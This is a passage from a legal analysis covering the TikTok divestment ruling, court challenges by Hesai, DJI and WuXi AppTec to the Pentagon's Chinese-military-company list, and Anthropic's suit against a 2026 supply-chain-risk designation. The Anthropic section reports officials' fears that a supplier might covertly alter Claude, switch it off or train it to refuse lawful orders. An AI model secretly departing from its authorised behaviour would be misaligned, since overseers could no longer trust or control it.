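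TikTok also argued that the law's narrow scope showed its stated purpose was not sincere, because other apps collect as much data. The justices replied that Congress may address one part of a problem at a time, and that TikTok combined enormous scale with exposure to a foreign adversary. They added that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

### Manipulation and secret evidence

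The justices did not decide whether the government may act to prevent covert manipulation of a feed. TikTok argued that this second reason for the law was about content and tainted the whole Act. The justices held that it made no difference, because Congress would have passed the Act because of data collection alone. The House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data, no legislator appeared to dispute the danger of collecting it, and the votes were 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

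The Court's view of Congress's motive was a guess from a short record, and one part of the Act fits it imperfectly. The Act bars cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, which seems to reflect a concern about what people see. The justices accepted the government's answer that ByteDance trains the algorithm on users' data, so cooperating on the algorithm would mean sharing that data.

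The justices also did not consider the government's classified evidence. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that a party should be able to show that the evidence against it is untrue. He suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules look for a fairer way to handle secret evidence.

Gorsuch voted to uphold the Act but had doubts about much of the main opinion. He complained that he had been given two weeks to resolve a major case, and had "serious reservations" about calling the law content neutral. He praised his colleagues for not endorsing the manipulation argument, since "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He upheld the Act because he thought the interest in protecting the data was compelling and the years of failed negotiations showed that milder measures would not work. Justice Sonia Sotomayor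 wrote that the First Amendment plainly applied and that the Court should have said so, but she otherwise agreed with the main opinion.

### A year without enforcement

President Biden had already said he would leave enforcement to his successor, Fitzhenry reports in *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (2025). Trump, who had changed his mind about the app since 2020, had asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban. The justices did not mention his request, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. TikTok shut down its U.S. service late on January 18 and restored it the next day, before many users had noticed the outage, the law firm Wiggin and Dana wrote in its *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

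On January 20, his first day in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He did not use the Act's one-time extension, which required him to certify progress toward a sale. He renewed the pause in April, in June and twice in September, so it lasted until January 2026, about nine months longer than that extension would have allowed.

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until February 13, 2025, when they had letters from Attorney General Pam Bondi saying that they had broken no law and that the Justice Department gave up any claim against them. Bondi reasoned that the Act should not be read to intrude on the President's core powers over national security and foreign affairs, and that President Trump had found a sudden shutdown would interfere with those powers. The theory is bold because Congress had legislated on exactly this subject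 and the Supreme Court had just upheld the law. If the theory were right, a President could suspend almost any security statute.

Such a theory is very hard to bring before a judge. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress had given only the Attorney General the power to sue under the Act, and the companies that benefited from non-enforcement had no reason to complain.

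### The sale

On September 25, 2025, Trump declared that a proposed sale would be a qualified divestiture. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, and a new joint venture took over the American app and its users' data. Oracle, Silver Lake (a private equity firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company) each hold 15 percent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, and other investors own the rest. Oracle had been a prospective partner in 2020, together with Walmart, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

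The Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if investors from that country own at least 20 percent of it, and ByteDance's share is just under that. The Act also requires an end to any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, and it is less clear that the deal meets this requirement. The joint venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and is to retrain it on American data under Oracle's supervision, while ByteDance keeps the advertising and shopping businesses. Licensing a copy is arguably not cooperation, but the continuing ties in advertising and shopping are hard to describe as no relationship. The Act leaves it to the President to determine whether a deal complies, and no court appears to have ruled on whether he did so correctly.

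### What the government won

The Supreme Court's ruling had some effect. ByteDance had resisted a sale since 2020, and it gave up control of the American app only after it had run out of legal arguments. Shortly before the ruling, AEI's *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban* (2024) predicted that TikTok would probably survive its loss in the D.C. Circuit, which it did, but under different owners.

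The power to set the terms, however, passed from Congress to the President. Congress had fixed a date, a single extension and a list of conditions. Once the ban was lawful but unenforced, ByteDance and its suppliers depended on Trump's continued goodwill, and he could decide when the pause ended, who was an acceptable buyer and how complete the break had to be. The injunctions of 2020 had protected TikTok much more firmly because the government had to obey them. Bondi's letters offered less protection, since the government normally has five years to seek civil penalties and a later Attorney General might argue that Bondi had no power to waive them.

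The long pause is also relevant to how much weight judges should give to claims of urgency. The justices decided a major speech case in a month and deferred to the government's judgment that ByteDance's access to Americans' data was a grave danger. The executive branch then let that access continue for another year. This does not prove that the danger was unreal, since the judgment was partly Congress's, and Congress never withdrew it. But a company challenging a later designation that the government calls urgent can fairly ask the court to consider what officials have done about the danger as well as how they describe it.

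## Hesai, DJI and WuXi AppTec: the Pentagon's new list in court

TikTok could challenge the 2024 law only under the Constitution. A company on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list can also sue under the APA, and a judge then examines the Pentagon's reasons. That list replaced the one that had named Xiaomi and Luokung. The sensor maker Hesai and DJI, the world's largest drone maker, sued in 2024. WuXi AppTec, which tests and manufactures drugs for other companies, sued in June 2026. In August 2026 judges in Washington found fault with how the Pentagon had handled all three, but suspended only WuXi AppTec's listing.

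### Who counts as a Chinese military company

Section 1260H lets the Pentagon list a company on either of two grounds. The first, which resembles the 1998 law, covers companies that the PLA or another named state body owns or controls, companies that act on such a body's behalf and, since the 2024 amendment, companies affiliated with one. The named bodies now include the police, the industry ministry, the commission that manages state-owned companies (SASAC) and the agency that oversees defense science (SASTIND).

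The second route is new. It covers any company that is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The 1998 law did not mention military-civil fusion. Congress listed eight kinds of contributor, including companies that:

- knowingly receive state assistance through science programs begun by China's military planners
- are affiliated with the industry ministry
- have premises in a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone"
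- advertise on a platform for buying military equipment
- hold a license for military production

The eighth category is any other company that the Secretary of Defense considers appropriate. A company can fit several of these categories without having state owners, military customers or military products. In 2024 Congress also specified that some Chinese government titles, including "Little Giant", count as assistance. Hesai said in a brief that thousands of companies hold that title, including makers of clothing and watches.

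Much therefore depends on whether the other half of the phrase, "to the Chinese defense industrial base", adds a requirement. Congress did not define those words. If they do add one, they are the main protection for an ordinary Chinese business. Otherwise, a company can be listed for having an office in certain industrial parks.

### What a listing now costs

The 2021 law attached no immediate consequences to a listing, as Holland & Knight (2026) noted, but Congress has since added some. From June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company, or hire a contractor whose lobbyist also represents one. The Department of Homeland Security faces a similar ban, and the Energy Department may not give listed companies certain grants and loans. A wider ban on buying their products through third parties has yet to take effect, according to Business Today's *China's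 DJI May Get Exemption From Pentagon Drone Ban List* (2026).

Being on the Section 1260H list has more serious consequences for biotechnology companies. Under the BIOSECURE Act of December 2025, the White House budget office must name "biotechnology companies of concern" by December 18, 2026, and may choose only companies on that list. Once the restrictions start, federal agencies may not buy from the named companies or hire contractors that use their services on federal work. A drug maker with government contracts therefore has a reason to leave a listed supplier before any ban applies.

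### Hesai and the meaning of "contributor"

Hesai makes lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses to map a car's surroundings in three dimensions. Its parent company trades on Nasdaq. The Pentagon listed Hesai without warning in January 2024, solely because of its supposed affiliation with China's industry ministry. Officials did not think they had to show separately that it contributed to the country's defense industry.

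Hesai sent the Pentagon a rebuttal in March, with a sworn statement from its chief executive, and sued in May. Judge Paul Friedman would not add the rebuttal and statement to the administrative record because they had arrived after the Pentagon's decision. Hesai could not have sent them sooner because it learned of the listing only when the Pentagon published it.

Eleven days before the hearing that September, the government asked for a delay, saying it had new information. On October 15 the Pentagon took Hesai off the list and put it back within hours, on four grounds instead of one and with a separate finding that the company contributed to the defense industrial base. Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, said his team was "briefly elated, and then crushed" (Todd 2026, *Litigators of the Week*).

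In *Hesai Technology Co. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), decided on July 11, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Friedman upheld the new listing. He found one of the four grounds sufficient. Hesai had built or planned development centers in two industrial zones, in Chongqing and Jiading, whose managers promoted cooperation between civilian and military industry. Hesai objected that companies such as Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would qualify on the same basis. Friedman answered that Congress had written "residing in" and required nothing more at this step.

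On the second half of the phrase, the government first argued that any company on the list of eight automatically contributed to the defense industrial base. Friedman rejected this because it would make half the provision redundant. The government also argued that a company contributes if its product has both civilian and military uses. He rejected that too, since almost every product does.

Hesai argued that only companies supplying defense goods to the Chinese government or military should count as contributors to China's defense industrial base. Friedman thought this too narrow, because the Pentagon's own dictionary defines the defense industrial base by what companies can make, and a rule limited to suppliers would miss the civilian innovation that China's policy aims to exploit. Under his intermediate test, a company contributes if its product or technology has "substantial military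 application or benefit", even if the Chinese military never buys it.

This test limits the Pentagon, but it depends much more on the technology than on the company. Hesai submitted evidence that sensors from Ouster, an American competitor, had apparently been found on modified Russian or Chinese military vehicles. Friedman reasonably used this to show that lidar is useful to armies, but it does not show what Hesai had contributed to China's. He also accepted that the statute might cover the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies, so their main protection would also depend on how useful their products are in war.

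The evidence specific to Hesai was thin. The Pentagon cited three sources on its contribution:

- a company profile that did not contain the word "military"
- an article about a type of laser that did not mention Hesai
- an article in Defense One, a defense news site

The government's lawyer conceded that the finding rested mainly on the third, which explained how lidar could guide self-driving military vehicles and briefly suggested a link between Hesai and a state company that supplies the PLA with electronics. The Pentagon also had evidence that Hesai had worked on two state-backed research projects between 2017 and 2021, for agencies whose work includes promoting military-civil fusion.

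Friedman found this sufficient under a standard he described as requiring "more than a scintilla" of evidence, and he deferred to the Pentagon's expertise in military technology. That deference makes sense on whether lidar helps an army. It is harder to justify on the government's other point, that lidar might gather data for China if American agencies bought it, because that would endanger American buyers rather than contribute to Chinese arms production.

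### DJI: three grounds rejected and one upheld

The Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022. DJI petitioned for removal in July 2023, but the Pentagon refused and listed it again in January 2024. DJI received an explanation only in September 2024, after it warned that it would sue. It sued that October, and the Pentagon listed it once more in January 2025, this time giving it a report with four grounds. Friedman, who heard this case as well, rejected three of those grounds in *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in September 2025.

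**State ownership.** Pentagon officials found that three state-owned investors had put money into DJI, but did not know how much. Friedman accepted, based on commercial database reports, that one of them still held shares. But he read "owned" to require some degree of control, as Judge Contreras had when interpreting the 1998 law, and nobody could show control without knowing the size of the stake. A DJI executive swore that this investor had left in June 2023, that another had never invested, and that the third had only held a passive stake in a fund run by an American company. Friedman could not consider her statement because it was outside the record.

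One DJI employee had led part of an industry ministry research project until 2022, and the company had helped the ministry draft a national safety standard for civilian drones. Friedman dismissed the research project because an employee's past work does not affiliate the company with the ministry. He gave more weight to the drafting, but held that one past instance of cooperation was not the close association that both sides agreed the law required.

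On the enterprise zone ground, Pentagon officials confused two development zones in Xi'an and implied that one of them contained DJI's headquarters, which is in Shenzhen, hundreds of miles away. Their remaining evidence was DJI's 2019 announcement that it planned to build a research center in Xi'an. DJI did rent an office in the relevant zone, and had said so in its first complaint, weeks before the Pentagon finished its report. Officials could have won on this ground if they had cited the office, but they had not, and Judge Friedman would not let their lawyers rely on it afterwards.

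The court upheld state assistance as a ground for listing DJI. In 2020 China's National Development and Reform Commission, an economic planning agency that also helps prepare the country for war, recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". According to a Chinese business article in the record, these centers receive tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 15 million yuan, about $2 million.

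DJI pointed out that other centers made dishwashers and sausages, and compared the title to the award that had failed as evidence against Xiaomi. Friedman replied that the new law was far less demanding. The assistance need not be military, as long as it comes through a science program started by an agency in China's military planning system. He added that the separate contribution requirement would protect companies with no military importance.

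DJI also argued that the article showed only that it could claim the benefits, not that it received them. Friedman inferred that DJI had received them because it had applied for and received many other state subsidies. The inference is reasonable, since companies seldom refuse tax breaks. But receiving tax breaks is weak evidence of ties to the Chinese military, which makes the contribution requirement especially important.

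### The finding that no judge had read

Friedman also held that DJI met the contribution requirement. In the public version of the Pentagon's report, officials had blacked out everything but the heading of the section on contribution, and he chose not to read the classified version. Instead he relied on the government's briefs and on evidence elsewhere in the record that fighters in Russia and Ukraine had fitted DJI drones with small explosives. He thought it irrelevant that DJI forbids such use.

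On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed this part of the ruling. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense*, called it a plain violation of the Chenery rule, under which judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. No judge had checked whether the Pentagon's reasons had anything to do with the drones in Ukraine.

He returned the question to Friedman, who may now read the classified record and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should see any of it. One of DJI's lawyers has a top-secret clearance, according to Todd, so Friedman could let that lawyer see some of the record without showing it to the company.

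The ruling leaves the Pentagon with a good chance of keeping DJI on the list. Garcia upheld the state assistance finding, reasoning that an article saying the centers "enjoy" benefits naturally suggests that they receive them. He also rejected DJI's complaint that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said were recognized centers too. The Pentagon had never decided whether those companies qualified, so DJI could not accuse it of deciding similar cases differently. Officials therefore don't have to investigate every comparable company before listing one, but this makes selective listing very hard to challenge.

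Both sides agreed that the law requires a separate finding of contribution, so Garcia assumed that it does without deciding the point. If a later court disagrees, state assistance alone could justify a listing, and dishwasher makers would lose the protection that Friedman had promised them. The appeals court neither approved nor rejected Friedman's "substantial military application" test.

DJI remains on the list while Friedman reconsiders the case, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. The Pentagon had meanwhile listed it again in June 2026 under the amended law. The new listing revived versions of the three grounds that Friedman had rejected, with an "indirect" affiliation with SASAC replacing state ownership. It also added two grounds, that DJI was affiliated with the People's Armed Police and that it held the state title of "Single Champion". Garcia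 noted that it was unclear if the facts supported these new reasons. DJI may therefore win its current case and still have to challenge the June listing.

### The right to answer before a listing

DJI and Hesai argued that the Pentagon had violated due process by listing them without notice. Because damage to their reputations alone was not enough, they also had to show either that the government had taken away a legal right or that the stigma had largely shut them out of their trade.

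On appeal, DJI argued only that the stigma was severe enough. It had lost some large customers, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But Garcia cited an estimate that DJI held 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market, and a share that large made the claim nearly hopeless. DJI mentioned that it could no longer sell to the Pentagon but did not develop an argument that this deprived it of a legal right, so Garcia held that it had forfeited the point.

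Hesai made that argument and won four days later. Writing for a different panel in *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) relied on a 1971 Supreme Court case about a police chief who posted notices forbidding liquor stores to sell to a named woman. The notices disgraced her and took away a right other people had. A Section 1260H listing likewise disgraces a company and bars it from government contracts.

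The government objected that Hesai had not named a contract it wanted. Garcia answered that losing the right to compete was enough, just as the woman had not needed to show that she planned to buy liquor.

Garcia took the required procedure from the D.C. Circuit's rulings on terrorist designations. Before making a listing final, the Pentagon must tell the company what it intends to do, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply, at least in writing. It may postpone these steps if it shows a particular need to. The government suggested that a warned company might move its assets into new entities or hide its owners. Garcia accepted that this could matter in some cases, but the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do either.

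According to MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025), Friedman had thought the lack of notice harmless because Hesai had sent the Pentagon letters in March and April 2024 rebutting its main claims. But those letters answered the first listing. The October decision contained new grounds and evidence, which Hesai saw only after the Pentagon had decided. Garcia refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference.

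He still did not cancel the listing. He followed the terrorism cases, in which the court had left designations in force while the government corrected its procedure. Cancelling the 2024 listing would also have achieved little, because the Pentagon had listed Hesai again in June 2026. Hesai proved that the Pentagon had violated the Constitution and gained another chance to persuade the same officials. The ruling does more for companies not yet on the list, which can now insist on seeing the unclassified evidence in time to answer it. If DJI challenges its own June listing, it could presumably make the argument it forfeited.

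### WuXi AppTec's three misread sources

WuXi AppTec had much more contact with the Pentagon before its listing. It briefed officials in August 2024, answered their written questions and stayed off the January 2025 list. After Congress widened the law, the company asked for another meeting, which took place in November 2025. It did not know that the Deputy Secretary of Defense had already told Congress in October that WuXi AppTec belonged on the list.

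In February 2026 the Pentagon released a new list that included WuXi AppTec, and withdrew it about an hour later. On June 8 the company wrote to dispute the reasons given in February. Hours later the Pentagon posted a list with the same one-sentence explanation, that SASAC indirectly owned WuXi AppTec and that the company was "indirectly affiliated" with SASTIND and the PLA. The company first saw the 23-page May 29 report behind that explanation after it had sued.

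In *WuXi AppTec Co. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia checked the report against its sources and found that officials had misread the evidence for each of the three grounds.

As evidence of ownership, Pentagon officials had written that a fund tied to a state aircraft maker held 5.32 percent of WuXi AppTec. In the web post they cited, 5.32 percent was the share of the fund's money invested in the company. Judge Boasberg compared this to a household putting 5 percent of its savings into a large company's stock, which would not give it 5 percent of the company. WuXi AppTec calculated that the fund's shares were worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of the company. A 5.32 percent stake would have cost more than 40 times everything the fund owned.

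To link WuXi AppTec to SASTIND, officials cited five sets of drug studies that the company had supposedly run in partnership with universities under the agency's supervision. Their only source was a table of approvals from China's science ministry. The table listed drug companies as applicants, university hospitals as hosts of the studies, and WuXi AppTec only as a "third-party laboratory". It also listed the University of Michigan as an applicant, a role more directly connected to the approval. Boasberg wrote that, by the Pentagon's logic, Michigan would be a Chinese military company.

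The PLA ground rested on one more entry in the table, for a study at a PLA hospital. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk had applied for the approval, and a WuXi AppTec subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

The government invoked the rule that judges must respect an agency's choice between plausible readings of the evidence, but Boasberg found the Pentagon's readings implausible. He did not decide whether a tiny shareholding could ever count as ownership, or whether laboratory work could amount to affiliation, because the Pentagon had not considered either question. He did doubt that the law covers "indirect affiliation", since "directly or indirectly" most naturally modifies ownership and control.

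### The customers who left

WuXi AppTec asked for a preliminary injunction, so it had to prove harm that a later victory could not repair, and its evidence was unusually good. Customers in the United States provided about 70 percent of its revenue in 2025, and many of them hold federal contracts or receive federal money. Within weeks of the listing, one American drug company paused all dealings with it and another put every joint project on hold. Two customers ended or moved programs, saying they needed to protect or obtain government funding. A supplier stopped shipments, and an online marketplace for research services made the company's offerings available only to customers who obtained an exception.

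The government replied that these losses were small compared with the company's annual revenue of $6.7 billion, and that several customers had said they would return once it was off the list. Neither argument persuaded Boasberg. The losses covered only the first weeks and were still growing. Moving a drug to another manufacturer can require validating the process again and making new filings with the Food and Drug Administration, and a customer that has already done this is unlikely to repeat it in order to return.

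The government also argued that the feared harm depended on the future BIOSECURE list. Boasberg did not try to predict that list. Customers were already leaving because of the Section 1260H listing.

On August 7, 2026, he barred the Pentagon from giving effect to the listing while the case continues, and refused to suspend his order during any appeal. He accepted that the government had a serious interest in protecting military supply chains, but thought an accurate list would serve the public better. Agencies may still decline to hire WuXi AppTec for other reasons, and the Pentagon may list the company again if it describes the evidence correctly.

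### Why the three records led to different results

WuXi AppTec won the most because the court could find the Pentagon's mistakes by comparing its claims with its sources. Courts defer to an agency's doubtful inferences, such as the one that DJI receives the benefits that come with its title, but not to its false statements about what a source contains. The Pentagon also had no classified evidence against WuXi AppTec, so Boasberg could review every reason in public. In DJI's case, the classified section delayed that review by almost a year and may still lead the court to uphold the listing.

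Hesai's record had fewer plain errors. The Pentagon had the locations of the company's facilities right, and the dispute was over their legal significance. Whether one news article is enough to prove a contribution remains unsettled, because the D.C. Circuit decided the case on due process.

Timing also mattered. WuXi AppTec sued the day after the list appeared in the Federal Register and sought an injunction within three weeks. Hesai and DJI instead pursued final judgments, and their names stayed on the list while their cases proceeded.

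The Hesai ruling might have prevented much of the WuXi AppTec litigation. WuXi AppTec had met officials and answered their questions, but it never saw the fund post or the table of studies, so it could not tell them what they had misread. A short letter could have corrected the 5.32 percent figure before the company lost any customers. Early disclosure would not always help a company, because it also lets officials correct their errors and write a stronger report.

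### Companies removed without a judgment

The Pentagon can also end a case by delisting the company. It did so with Xiaomi in a 2021 settlement, and with AMEC, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, which sued in August 2024 and came off the Section 1260H list that December. Neither case produced a final ruling that another company could use.

Delisting can give a company little protection. The Pentagon removed Hesai from the list in October 2024 but replaced its weak listing, which rested on one ground, with a stronger one, and both sides had to file their arguments again. The Pentagon must reissue the list every year, so it has regular opportunities to do the same to other companies. In its December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China also pressed the Pentagon to add companies in biotechnology, large AI models and smart devices. Business Today reported that a growing number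 of Chinese companies were challenging their listings.

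## Anthropic in San Francisco: a designation struck down as retaliation

Anthropic held a Top Secret clearance when the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026. No other American company has received that designation. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model for two purposes under a contract. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco blocked one of the Department's two designations in March and struck it down in August, holding that officials had punished the company for criticizing them.

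### The contract and the ultimatum

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, or program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic made a version for them, Claude Gov, in March 2025. In July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

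Anyone who uses Claude accepts a usage policy. The military's version allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without direct human control. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

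In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. Officials demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

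Both sides also argued in public. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for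 national defense. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that Anthropic had "delivered a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Department to designate the company and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

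Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, one under Section 3252 and one under Section 4713. Anthropic received the letters the next day and sued on March 9. It challenged the Section 3252 designation and the two social media orders in San Francisco, and the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit.

### The Department's argument

The Department held that military decisions belong to the President and the officials he appoints, within limits set by law, and that a supplier that adds its own limits gains a say over operations the law permits. Michael said that at a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either restriction. A commander in the middle of an operation might not have time for that call.

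Officials also doubted that the model would perform when they needed it. Michael called Claude a "black box" because engineers cannot fully predict a large language model's behavior by inspecting it. He feared that a company with moral objections to some military uses could switch the model off or change its behavior. The government's lawyers later focused on a subtler fear, that Anthropic might secretly build its own judgments into a future version of Claude.

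These are serious reasons to choose another supplier. Nobody disputed that the Department could do so, and Anthropic had offered to help. The case was about whether officials could also impose a designation and a boycott.

### What Section 3252 covers

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became Section 3252. The Pentagon was worried at the time about malicious code and counterfeit parts in equipment from a global industry. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on or damage it. These systems include those used for intelligence work, military command and weapons. In 2012, the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

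The Secretary may exclude a designated supplier from these systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Section 3252 does not let him exclude it from other agencies or forbid military contractors to deal with it in their other business. Trump's order and the boycott in Hegseth's post therefore went well beyond the statute.

### The injunction of March 26

At a hearing on March 24, the government's lawyers abandoned much of what Hegseth had announced. They told Lin that they knew of no statute authorizing his ban on commercial dealings and that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When she asked why he had issued it, one of them answered, "I don't know". They still would not agree to an order forbidding the Department to enforce it. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), the government also conceded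 that, even under the formal designation, a contractor could use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system.

Lin granted a preliminary injunction two days later. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she found that Anthropic would probably win on its free speech, due process and APA claims, and that the harm was immediate. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they had doubts about working with it, and a partner had switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

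The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order or the Section 3252 designation, but explicitly left the Department free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for a stay. The next day the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, restored Anthropic's products to its systems.

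The government then wanted the San Francisco case to wait for the appeal and the D.C. Circuit. Lin refused, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Both sides asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Lin ruled on August 27 in a 59-page opinion.

### Free speech and the question of motive

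A company claiming retaliation under the First Amendment has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

The government argued that statements about a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was discussing how far the government should be able to use advanced AI, a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter others. As evidence of motive, Lin relied on the two posts, which attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and on a four-page memo that Michael had written to justify the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an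 "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The harder question was what officials would have done if Anthropic had refused the same terms in silence. The government had some good evidence that it was reacting to the refusal. On February 24 Hegseth had demanded only that the company accept all lawful uses, not that Amodei stop talking to reporters. In March the government's lawyers said that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had agreed. Lin answered that this was the wrong comparison, because a company can lose a contract for refusing a term and also be punished further for criticizing it.

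She had three main reasons for finding that the speech caused the government's measures. The military had used Claude under the same restrictions without complaint, no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the government announced the measures the day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence than she suggested, because the talks deadlocked at the same moment, which could also explain the measures.

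Lin also relied on a later filing in which the government said that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. She read this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. Her reading goes too far, because officials may worry about a risk without acting on it. But the government had the burden of proof, and it never explained why a disagreement over two military uses required every civilian agency to drop Claude. That unexplained breadth is better evidence of punishment than the timing of the response.

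The government asked for a more lenient test, which weighs speech against an agency's practical needs when the agency acts as an employer or as a customer ending a contract. Lin held that this test did not apply because the government had used its power over third parties by telling private companies whom they could deal with. She added that the government would lose even under that test, since such broad measures did nothing to reduce the risk it described. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

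### No chance to answer

On due process, Lin could rely on the D.C. Circuit's Hesai ruling, issued nine days earlier. Like Hesai, Anthropic had suffered an official stigma and lost its right to compete for government work. The government pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

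The government could not show urgency. It had worked with Anthropic under the disputed terms for more than a year, and Hegseth wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six more months. The Department also had no secrets to protect in the administrative record, since it put all of it on the public docket.

Anthropic had known since February 24 that a designation was possible, but it saw the factual basis only after it sued. Lin thought notice would have mattered because Michael's main technical claim was wrong, and the company could easily have corrected it.

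Under the judge's ruling, the Department may still make a Section 3252 designation before giving notice when it can show urgency or when the target is a foreign adversary without due process rights.

### The ban on contractors' dealings

The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But it argued that his post was not a final agency action, which the APA requires for judicial review, because he could not have meant to issue an order beyond his authority.

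Lin rejected this argument because it would protect an agency's most plainly unlawful orders from review. Hegseth headed the Department, had written "effective immediately" and "This decision is final", and had never withdrawn the order. The Department could also have enforced it quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it. Law firms had taken the order seriously enough to tell military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

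### Sabotage and open refusal

Michael had reasoned that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in Section 3252. Lin held that it did not, because Congress was concerned with covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and asked the Department to agree to them.

The government's better argument was that the Department did not need to prove any sabotage, because the statute covers a risk that an adversary "may" sabotage a system. The government argued that a company that was hostile to the Department's aims and had questioned how the military used Claude might resort to sabotage if it could not get its way.

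Lin replied that even the greatest deference to such a prediction requires some reason to expect sabotage, and the Department had none. Many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update if they wanted to. If asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms made a supplier an adversary, the definition would no longer limit the Secretary.

That is a sound reading of "sabotage" and "maliciously", but Lin said less about the broader phrase "otherwise subvert". The government could argue that a company subverts a system by secretly training a model to refuse lawful orders, even if the company believes it is preventing harm. Lin would probably still have asked for evidence that Anthropic was likely to do this. In March she only assumed that an American company could count as an "adversary", and she decided the case in August without settling that question.

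### The procedural errors

Lin's heading for this part of her opinion described the procedural errors as conceded, because the government mainly argued that they were harmless. Hegseth had written the required sentence about less intrusive measures. But the law also required him to explain to congressional committees which measures he had considered, and his six identical letters to them discussed none.

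The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganization in 2025, but the Department had not changed the regulation. The rule keeps the official who negotiates with a supplier from also judging the risk it poses.

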